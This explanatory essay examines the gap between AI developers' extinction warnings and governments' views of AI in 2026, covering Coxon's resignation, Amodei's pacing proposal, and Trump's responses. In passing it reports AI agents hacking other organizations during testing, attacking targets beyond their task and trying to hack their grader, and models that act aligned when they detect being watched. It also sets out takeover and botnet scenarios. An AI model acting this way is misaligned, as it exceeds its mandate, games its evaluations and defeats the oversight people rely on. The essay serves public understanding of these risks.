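# The gap between AI developers' risk warnings and governments' view of AI, and what it does to regulation and international coordination

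## What do AI developers and governments disagree about?

The companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) and the governments that might regulate them disagree about what the danger is, how serious it is, and how soon it could arrive. In the second week of September 2026, for example, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI do what people intend, publicly agreed and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. Two days after Coxon quit, reporters asked President Donald Trump whether he had any concern about AI leading to human extinction. Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026) reports that he answered, "No,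 I don't have any." He worried instead that the United States might fail to "win AI" against China.

Developers and governments are also divided among themselves. The European Commission called for global rules that same week (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican and a vocal advocate of beating China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" (Axios, *The AI twilight zone*). Two years earlier, a bipartisan group of four senators had asked for an assessment of how large the risks of very advanced AI would be (*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, 2024). At the end of 2026, the disagreement is probably widest between the most worried laboratory staff and the White House.

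### The basic terms

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control, up to extinction. Philosophers use a narrower term, existential risk, for the most extreme part of that range. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) adopts Nick Bostrom's definition, which covers the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth and the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its future potential. An engineered disease that killed a billion people would be catastrophic but not existential if civilization recovered.

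*New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), an Associated Press explainer in ABC7 Los Angeles, describes two broad routes to such an outcome. Criminals or a hostile state could use AI as a weapon, or people could lose control, meaning that AI systems act against people's wishes and nobody can stop or correct them. "Going rogue" means something weaker. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, goes rogue when it does something beyond the task it received, even if its operators can still switch it off. This has already happened. In July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that their models had hacked into other organizations during testing. Fear of the larger loss of control goes back decades. As early as 1951, Alan Turing predicted that machines would eventually take control.

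Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a loose name for AI that can match or surpass people across a broad range of intellectual tasks. Superintelligence ordinarily means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, and Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) still described such machines as hypothetical. But the US administration now also uses the term for AI of every kind. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. According to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026), SI means whatever US law already defines as AI. That definition includes ordinary software that makes predictions or recommendations, such as a shopping site's recommendation engine.

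The US government now uses "superintelligence" for what China still calls "AI". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two governments' accounts of an agreement they reached that month. The White House refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and the Chinese State Council to an "AI Dialogue". An American official who talks about the risks of superintelligence may therefore mean the risks of AI in general, such as fraud by chatbot, so the term is not evidence that the administration now shares Coxon's view.

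### Likelihood, timing and priority

People can disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, how soon it could happen, and whether it is the most important danger. It helps to consider these questions separately because different evidence would settle each one.

Experts disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, and *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4%, depending on the wording of the question, saw at least a 10% chance of consequences as serious as human extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites a 2023 survey with a mean estimate of 14.4% over the next hundred years, and individual estimates ranging from effectively zero to 99.9%, the figure given by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. These are opinions, they predate the models of 2026, and a few very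 high answers can raise a mean. Still, a lower estimate would not be enough for an official to dismiss the risk, because even a 1% chance of killing eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths. The official would have to think the chance is close to zero, or distrust that kind of arithmetic for an event nobody has ever observed, which is defensible.

People who take the risk seriously give very different dates for it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies devoted more time to safeguards. Coxon spoke of the end of the decade and Hubinger of ten years. Forecasts have also moved earlier. In a survey that Bostrom cited in 2014, the median expert expected human-level AI around 2040 to 2050. By 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of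 the field, expected AGI between 2028 and 2030. An official who relied on the older forecasts could accept the danger in principle and still leave it to a successor.

Some experts are concerned about catastrophic AI risks without seeing them as urgent. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which 77% of experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. If everyone answered both questions, at least 19% held both views. However, answers about how far away AGI is correlated strongly with respondents' other beliefs, so concern and urgency are not fully separate.

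Officials who agree about the risk can still disagree about priorities. Two officials could both accept a 10% probability and a 2035 date, but one might think a Chinese lead would be worse, or more certain, than losing control of AI. Trump's reply in September disputed both the risk and its priority, since he denied the danger and named a bigger one. Cruz accepts that the danger exists but still wants to win the race. Better evidence about the risk might persuade someone in Trump's position. It would be less likely to persuade someone in Cruz's position, who would need a reason to think the United States could slow down without losing.

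### Four framings

Much of the disagreement about priority comes from framing, or which problem people see a technology as posing. The framing suggests who should deal with the problem and how. Four framings recur in what governments write about AI.

The near-term framing focuses on AI's present products and effects, such as chatbots, job losses, fraud and risks to children. The natural tools for addressing these are consumer law, labor law and product rules. Most of the American backlash before September 2026 was about near-term concerns; Axios lists lost jobs, deepfakes (fabricated images or recordings of real people), power bills and data centers. The European Union's AI Act partly fits this framing, since it sets duties by type of system and requires stricter oversight of those it classes as "high-risk".

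The competition framing treats AI as a contest between states in which the main danger is falling behind, so domestic rules look like a self-imposed handicap. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the Trump administration released on July 23, 2025, begins by stating that America is "in a race to achieve global dominance". The next day, the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) collected praise from the technology industry, much of which is comfortable with this framing.

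The catastrophic framing puts mass death and loss of control first. Its best-known text is the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence that leading AI scientists and executives signed in 2023. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" (quoted in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, 2026) and names pandemics and nuclear war as risks of the same order. The comparison matters for policy because states handle nuclear weapons with treaties and inspectors, not with consumer law.

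Many governments see AI mainly as an economic opportunity that they risk missing. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), a study of African AI strategies, found that this framing was "universal and dominant" and that safety provisions were shallow and mostly about near-term harms. These governments hope that AI will improve public services and let them skip stages of building infrastructure. Their view, too, is far from the developers' warnings, but rivalry with China has little to do with the difference.

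A government can frame AI in several ways at once. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute, a state body that studies and tests advanced models, works on catastrophic risks as well as misuse and bias. In June 2026 the White House promised both the "best and safest tech" and continued global dominance (*President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). On November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of guarding against risks that America and China share, and of testing models before release, while the two countries compete. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports his speech and adds that in September Trump had been reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Wording alone is therefore weak evidence of what a government thinks. Its decisions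 matter more because they show which framing prevails when two conflict.

### From a warning to an agreement

The claim that the gap explains missing laws and treaties depends on several steps. Officials either believe a warning or do not, and that shapes the rules they write at home. Those rules and beliefs shape their negotiating position, and the positions on each side allow or prevent an agreement. Each step is plausible, but at each one something else could have produced the same outcome.

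A company may issue a warning because its staff have seen something alarming, since frontier developers work with new models weeks before the public does. But a warning also advertises a powerful product, and it can make regulatory capture easier, meaning that an industry shapes rules for its own benefit, for example to keep out rivals. The content of a warning also doesn't explain how many people see it. Amodei had been saying similar things for years before a post by someone who had been at Anthropic for four months drew 142 million views on X.

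It is hard to tell whether officials believe a warning, because their public statements show only what they are willing to say. According to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026), the Pentagon rejected Coxon's warning while AI researchers backed it. Officials may reject a warning like this out of ignorance, or because they have examined the argument and found it weak, as some philosophers have. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges one of the two main arguments for extinction risk, that AI systems would tend to seek power because power is useful for almost any goal.

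Belief in existential risk from AI has led to policy at least sometimes. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* cites the international summit that UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak convened in 2023, and SB 1047, a bill aimed largely at existential risk that California's legislature passed in 2024. The governor then vetoed the bill. Lobbying, or fear of driving companies out of the state, can stop a measure even when most of the people involved accept the danger. A government can also impose binding rules on frontier developers to protect children or consumers without anyone involved believing that AI could cause extinction.

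Negotiating positions are just as ambiguous. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI and Chinese President Xi Jinping urged coordination on safety. Xi may take the danger more seriously, but a country that is behind gains when the leading country holds back, whatever it thinks of the danger, and Trump puts the American lead at about a year. A president who fully believed Coxon's post might still refuse global rules if he thought that lead was the best protection available.

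Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, has argued that a "lack of shared understanding of the stakes" is likely to undermine international agreements on AI, whoever turns out to be right about superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him in support of a similar view. He may be right, but Washington and Beijing also have other disputes. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that AI chips and export controls were still in dispute when the two presidents met. Even if the two governments agreed entirely about the danger, each would still need a way to check that the other was keeping its word.

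Some agreements do not need a shared belief. About two weeks after Trump said he had no concern about extinction, the U.S. and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on AI and an incident channel, a direct line for warning each other of a serious AI incident. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify. Bessent said that Trump and Xi also agreed in November that humans should always have a part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

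### Turning points, 2023 to 2026

- May 2023: AI scientists and executives sign the Statement on AI Risk.
- November 2023: Sunak hosts the first international summit on the dangers of advanced AI.
- September 2024: California's governor vetoes SB 1047.
- July 23, 2025: the Trump administration releases *America's AI Action Plan*.
- September 8–10, 2026: Coxon resigns with a warning of extinction, and Trump says he has no such concern.
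- September 25, 2026: the White House announces the US–China dialogue and incident channel.
- November 19, 2026: Trump opposes global AI rules in Shenzhen while Xi calls for coordination on safety.

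## What have the developers warned of, and how consistently?

People who later led AI companies were warning of extinction before those companies existed. Elon Musk called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014. A year later Sam Altman, soon to co-found OpenAI with Musk and others, said that AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, collected these remarks in a company-by-company record that runs to November 2025. The institute wants companies to warn more loudly, so its judgments of their tone should be read with some care, but it gives an outlet and a year for nearly every quotation.

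In 2023 the warnings reached governments. Altman wrote that OpenAI would proceed as if the risks were "existential" and called for global coordination on superintelligence. That May he urged the US Senate to introduce federal licensing and outside audits. The Statement on AI Risk came out at the end of the month, and the heads of three leading developers signed it: Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Anthropic president Daniela Amodei, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and two co-founders of Musk's xAI also signed. The institute's list of signatories includes nobody from Meta.

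The statement gives no probability, date or remedy, so someone who feared a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster this century could sign it alongside someone who expected disaster by 2030. It is good evidence that the signers wanted governments to take extinction seriously, but weak evidence that they agreed about anything else.

Later warnings were more specific. In July 2023, Dario Amodei warned Congress that AI could make it possible to create biological weapons within two to three years. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had blocked attempts to use its models for research that could have led to such weapons, according to ABC7 Los Angeles. The disclosure fits the warning, but because the attempts were blocked, we don't know whether the models' help would have been enough to create a weapon.

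### A softer tone, mostly from Altman

Altman changed his public position the most. In his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that living through the arrival of superintelligence would feel "impressive but manageable". He had asked the Senate for licensing in 2023, but in May 2025 he told lawmakers that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. He could still believe AI is dangerous and think licensing is a bad response.

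His company's formal statements changed less. In November 2025, OpenAI called the risks of superintelligent systems "potentially catastrophic" and asked whether the whole field should slow down as systems came closer to improving themselves.

Google's leaders gave mixed messages. Hassabis wanted governments to treat AI risk as seriously as climate change, and he called deception by AI systems "incredibly dangerous". Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told the international AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that the biggest risk "could be missing out". Officials who wanted a reason to worry less could cite Pichai.

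Anthropic hardly softened its warnings. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity" and thought that AI comparable to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027. He also predicted that AI might eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, so even the most worried chief executive was warning officials about near-term harms as well as catastrophic ones.

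In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on the risks of AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes its warnings of casualties "potentially in the millions or more" and of AI-enabled authoritarianism, which he said "terrifies" him. He also named AI companies as a danger, because they control large data centers and can influence tens or hundreds of millions of users. Yet he told readers to "avoid doomerism", by which he meant thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. He also rejected the remedy he would propose eight months later, writing that "stopping or even substantially slowing" the technology was "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would carry on if democracies stopped.

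### Coxon's resignation and the replies

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a seven-post thread on September 8, 2026. He had worked at OpenAI and then briefly at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model.

Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the competitive pressure they face, but he did not call it fake (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026). He said researchers can see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he told Axios (Mills, *Scoop*, 2026).

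Coxon feared future AI systems. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) quotes him predicting "superhuman systems that can hack anything" and will "acquire real power and resources". He told CNN that today's models scared him less than the idea of AI making itself more intelligent. *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), reports that he suggested "costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities" as a remedy. He also thought no private company should be making this decision alone.

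Coxon had no special authority on whether people can control superintelligence, but he was well placed to report what his colleagues believed. They were free to contradict him, but many supported him. Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% and added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", where alignment means making AI do what people intend. Anna Wang, who had worked at Google DeepMind before Anthropic, called Coxon's view "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Jason Wolfe of OpenAI was less sure. He had no probability for literal extinction but found the current pace "frankly terrifying". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces these posts among others. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the moment "calls for extreme caution", which supports the general concern more than Coxon's claims.

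Constantin reports that Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said more senior employees were generally more concerned. If so, officials can't dismiss the fear as the anxiety of junior staff. Senior people may be more concerned because they see more of the evidence. They may also have joined early, when few others were entering the field and those who already expected AI to become extremely powerful had the strongest reason to do so. Marks gave an impression, not survey results, so it is hard to tell these explanations apart.

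The replies also don't show what most employees think, because people who agreed had more reason to post. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher outside the two companies, disagrees with Coxon about extinction but thinks he was sincere. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026), Lambert guessed that a substantial group of employees at frontier AI companies hold views similar to Coxon's, but was unsure whether they are a majority. His guess seems about right on the public evidence.

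The day after Coxon quit, Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. He had led alignment work at OpenAI, where he invented a now-standard way of training models on human feedback, and later ran AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) warned of "a meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

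Christiano starts with the automation of AI research. Once AI systems can do all of it, each improvement in training produces more and better automated researchers, which can then find the next improvement. This loop might run faster than people can check its results. He called the evidence about its speed "very uncertain". OpenAI had predicted that it might be able to fully automate its research within 18 months, and Christiano's own estimate ranged from several months to several years. He told outsiders to judge every developer, including his new colleagues, by behavior they could verify.

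### Amodei's proposal to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on September 12, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He wrote that he had changed his mind over the previous few months, and he gave two reasons.

One was recursive self-improvement, the loop that worried Christiano. Amodei believed that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, including at Anthropic. The other was the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI startup. About a thousand agents took part, according to *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026). Amodei said they acted like a "fanatically devoted collective". They attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the grader that scored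 their performance.

The incident did little damage, so Amodei's argument is a projection from it. He worried that the next swarm, if it were just as badly aligned but had another six to twelve months of progress behind it, could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would fall far short of extinction, although he expected the possible harm to keep growing after that. The projection assumes that capabilities keep rising quickly and that neither the agents' behavior nor the internet's defenses improve enough to compensate. He did not give a probability for this outcome.

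He then set out three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

- **Companies** would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes offices, badges and company laptops. The evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess training as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and he committed Anthropic to this step without waiting for rivals.
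- **Democracies** would help their frontier developers agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". He said that some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government support.
- **Rivals such as China** would join wherever agreement and verification proved possible. Amodei thought a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest to reach. Testing models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement harder still. He compared that limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles while leaving each side its deterrent.

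Pacing, he wrote, "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thought even an extra year or two would be valuable now because researchers could use it. He argued that when others called for a pause in 2023, models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling strong ones, and he compared studying them to doing human psychology on bacteria. He called today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". This is a reasonable answer to the charge of inconsistency over timing, but a weaker one to his own January argument that authoritarian countries would keep going. He replied to that argument that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. Whether that is true depends on how close the rivals are.

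The three steps gave no number for the permitted rate of progress and no way to measure progress. Evaluators would verify and report, but Amodei did not list stopping a training run among their powers. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but he objected to letting the industry police itself, especially under the head of the company he thought was winning the race.

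In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation that would require risk assessment, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. By then, Anthropic had started working with its evaluators. Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

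### What the rivals endorsed

*Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) called the response a rare moment of agreement among competing companies. The companies did agree, but more firmly on some points than on others.

Altman made his clearest commitment on evaluators, calling employee-like access for them a "great idea" and saying OpenAI would do the same. He also welcomed a "federal framework" of safety standards, a partial return to his 2023 position. He was bolder than Amodei on one aspect of coordination, saying that companies need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before acting on safety. He was vaguer about speed, writing that pacing doesn't mean stopping but that development "should be slower than it otherwise could be", which almost any delay would satisfy. OpenAI did say it would hold off on going public in 2026 while it continued its safety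 work.

Musk agreed that AI development needs to slow down, but this opinion about the industry does not oblige his own company to admit an evaluator or delay a model. Hassabis had said for years that the world must not respond to AI as slowly as it had to climate change. His remarks in the Future of Life Institute's record support an urgent international response, which is compatible with limiting the speed of development, but they do not endorse such a limit.

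Amodei endorsed Coxon's position in part, telling CNN on September 13, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." paddo objected that the two men saw the same problem but differed on what to do about it, since Coxon had raised the idea of a temporary ban while Anthropic would keep building at a pace it chose. The objection is fair for the first step of the plan but less fair for the other two, which would require Anthropic to accept limits it had agreed with others.

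### Developers who disagree

For years, Meta was the main dissenter among the large companies. Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, said in 2024 that worries about AI as an existential threat were "complete B.S." He argued that nobody needed to worry about superintelligence until someone had at least "a hint of a design" for a machine more intelligent than a house cat, because people cannot usefully make something safe before they know how it will work. The intrusions of 2026 are evidence against the idea that current designs are too weak to be dangerous, at least in hacking, but they don't refute his broader view that such designs will not lead to superintelligence.

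Meta's president of global affairs at the time, Nick Clegg, compared the extinction debate to a "moral panic". Mark Zuckerberg was less dismissive. He thought it made sense to worry about biological weapons, and he lost sleep over an untrustworthy government or company getting very strong AI before others. He put deception by AI systems among the "longer-term theoretical risks" and said Meta focused more on the risks it could see today. In August 2026, Meta disclosed an actual incident in which one of its models had found ways around another company's digital security. The disclosure of a single incident doesn't show that Meta has changed its mind about extinction.

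Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has a large stake in how fast AI grows. In the week of Coxon's resignation, people circulated a quotation in which Huang supposedly called the thread "outlandish". The quotation is poor evidence of Huang's view because paddo looked for a primary source and found none.

Lambert made the most detailed case against the September warnings. He considers complete extinction so improbable that it "isn't worth discussing", but thinks AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure and biological risks are worth debating. He mainly disputes the idea of recursive self-improvement. He accepts that AI speeds up AI research, but expects the gains to be "lossy" because models are superhuman at some tasks, such as mathematics, and weak at others, such as intuition and creativity. People also still have to build the models and decide which projects get computing power, so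 the slower parts of the work limit overall progress even when AI speeds up other parts.

He also suspects that life inside the frontier companies distorts judgment, and says he and his friends outside find a "religious energy" there. He concedes that many of these researchers bet on AI early and have been "right again and again" about its capabilities, but he doesn't think this makes them right about what comes next. Lambert and Christiano's disagreement is therefore fairly narrow. Both expect AI to do more of the research, but they differ over how long human bottlenecks will hold it back, and no one has yet observed a fully automated laboratory that could settle the question.

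### How far the developers agree

**Likelihood.** The best-known estimates cover different outcomes and periods, so they are further apart than they look. Hubinger gave more than 10% for extinction within a decade, and in 2024 Musk gave 10 to 20% for AI that "goes bad", a much looser outcome. In November 2026 Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover in the next year alone at about 10% (Constantin, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, 2026). A 10% risk that recurred every year for ten years would add up to about 65%. Christiano did not say that it would recur, and people might survive a takeover, but his figure is clearly more urgent than Hubinger's minimum. Lambert and LeCun put the chance of extinction close to zero. Most of the people quoted here who work on frontier models think the risk is too high to ignore, but they have no shared method for measuring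 it.

Agreement on timing is stronger among those who are worried. Speaking as a private citizen, Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster, told a Senate subcommittee on September 30 that he saw about a 50% chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028. Amodei's botnet and Coxon's deadline fall in the same few years. But these forecasts are not independent, because nearly all of them assume that AI will speed up its own development. If Lambert is right about the bottlenecks, they could all be too early.

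Developers disagree most about what to do. Altman and Amodei want to slow down without stopping. Christiano thinks the companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft, partly because China could otherwise steal a superintelligence halfway through its development. In October 2025, Peng Zhang, chief executive of the Chinese developer Z.ai, signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it.

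Dan Selsam, who works on making OpenAI's models more capable, doubts that pacing will be enough. In his *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026), he welcomed outside oversight but warned that models are becoming too good at recognizing when someone is watching them. He wrote that they will "increasingly seem aligned even when they are not", and that further experiments will reveal little about how they would behave without human control. If he is right, Amodei's evaluators could have all the access they ask for and still approve a dangerous model.

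## How do governments describe AI?

Officials can underestimate how powerful AI will become or how dangerous it could be. People who fear AI often complain that officials see only chatbots and automation, but Trump doesn't seem to underestimate its power. He expects AI to determine which country comes out on top, though he rejects the idea that people could lose control of it. By contrast, many local American officials already expected serious harm from AI in 2022 and 2023, and Chinese officials have written about AI trying to take control from people.

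### Trump's answers in September 2026

Trump said on September 10 that he had no concerns about extinction, then returned to the subject repeatedly with varying answers. Three days later, at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, he told reporters "We can put guardrails" before complaining that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He accepted that some regulation was needed but gave no specifics, according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

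Trump was much harsher the next day. In posts quoted in ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), he called the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" a hoax and compared it to climate change, which he also calls a hoax. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". A week later he insisted that robots would not be attacking people any time soon and promised to speed AI up (Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026)). On September 29, after meeting some of the industry's best-known executives, he called for "tremendous self-regulation" (Raw Story's *Trump baffles with 'tremendous' claim after existential warning about AI* (2026)).

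These answers are hard to reconcile, because a hoax wouldn't need regulation. The meeting with executives may have changed his view a little, or he may have been thinking of hacking and fraud when he spoke of regulation, while still finding extinction absurd. Self-regulation also wouldn't weaken his position in the race with China, since it leaves every decision to the companies. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had taken much the same position on September 13. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) quotes Sacks telling companies that if their unreleased models scared them, they should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

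Trump shifted on guardrails within days but never on competition with China. In Doonbeg he said that "whoever wins with AI wins". The next day he wrote that China was the only one happy about what he called a conspiracy against AI and data centers. This consistency is good evidence that he thinks about AI mainly as a competition and judges safety proposals by how they would affect the American lead.

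Trump also seems to picture the danger differently from the people warning him. "The robots are not going to be taking over the world," he told Nvidia's Jensen Huang during a phone call at a Los Angeles event on September 14, according to Garekar. Amodei didn't mention robots in his essay two days earlier, which was about software agents. Trump may have been using "robots" as shorthand for AI, but if he meant it literally, he was denying a claim Amodei hadn't made.

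Trump had access to AI developers who were worried about the risks and to Huang, who considers the risks overblown, and he sided with Huang. In July, Stanciuc reports, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to build the means to control the pace of AI development. Altman met Trump in Dallas in the same week that Trump denied any concern about extinction, although what they discussed is not public.

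### The Action Plan and the Pentagon

The administration's written policy also treats AI as far more than chatbots. *America's AI Action Plan* opens with a statement by Trump that breakthroughs in fields such as AI could "reshape the global balance of power" and that America must therefore keep "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan's three pillars are innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security (Ford, 2025, *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*). In The White House's *White House Unveils America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said that "Winning the AI Race is non-negotiable." Sacks added in the same release that the country must put workers at the center and avoid "Orwellian uses of AI", so near-term concerns were present but secondary.

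According to the *2025 AI Action Plan* entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, the plan's priorities include model testing, national security assessments, biosecurity, and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Researchers who fear a catastrophe want all of these too. The list doesn't show how much money or authority each priority received, but it suggests that the officials who drafted the plan took some severe risks more seriously than one would expect from Trump's posts.

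The most prominent Pentagon response to Coxon came from Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer and a former Uber executive, at a defense industry conference in Washington on September 10. Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026) reports that Michael said it was easy to get caught in a "doom loop" in which AI puts 40% of Americans out of work and then destroys humanity. He attributed this to "fear of data centers, fear of change", combined in "one well-written tweet". He gave his view of why people were afraid but did not address whether a system smarter than its operators could be controlled. He thought the free market, cooperation within the industry and engagement with the government could reduce the harms.

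Michael was not a neutral judge of a warning from Anthropic, because he had helped lead the Pentagon's negotiations with the company over its demand for extra safeguards on military uses of its models. The talks collapsed earlier in 2026, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a threat to the US supply chain, and Anthropic sued. By the time Michael spoke, his department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers. Coxon had left Anthropic and was criticizing it, so the dispute gave Michael no direct reason to reject Coxon's warning. But it can't have made the Pentagon more receptive to talk of safeguards from anyone connected to the company.

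In June, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026) reported that Michael found the weaponization of models concerning and thought their makers had a duty to prevent it. That same month, the White House banned two of Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared that people could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. Garekar points out that the White House had to use export control law because no AI-specific safety law existed. Officials who thought of AI as just a chatbot would have had little reason to pull a product off the market on security grounds. The administration evidently believes that people could do great damage with AI, but it has shown much less sign of believing that AI could do such damage against everyone's wishes.

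### Congress

Members of Congress are more divided. On the day Michael spoke, some lawmakers were pushing for strict rules on extinction risk, according to The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026). A few had used similar language before. If Anyone Builds It's *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, a page by campaigners against superintelligence, quotes one elected official who called it "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now". Sounding very much like the most worried developers, the same official asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems, and whether that could lead to an independent AI that every country would have to deal with.

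Another quotation on the page is harder to interpret. The speaker opposes a measure that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years, and refuses to vote for "the development of skynet and the rise of the machines", a reference to the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. Someone who cared only about states' rights could have said the same thing. The campaigners also chose quotations that suited them, so their page proves that such politicians exist but is weak evidence of how many there are.

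Governments' descriptions of AI have probably changed somewhat over time. When Musk's xAI was still a new company, a Time essay observed that policymakers in Washington had "mostly dismissed AGI" as marketing hype or a metaphor, though a recent hearing might have begun to change that. By September 2026, congressional leaders were saying that something should be done about AI, but Garekar found no firm plans and little will to regulate.

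### What local officials expected

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a survey conducted twice, before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT. CivicPulse, a nonprofit that polls American officials, randomly sampled people elected to county, municipal and township governments serving more than 1,000 residents. Random sampling avoids a problem with quotations, which favor people who like to talk about AI. In the spring of 2022, 524 officials completed the survey, and 504 others did so in May and June 2023. About 57% of the respondents were Republicans and 36% were Democrats.

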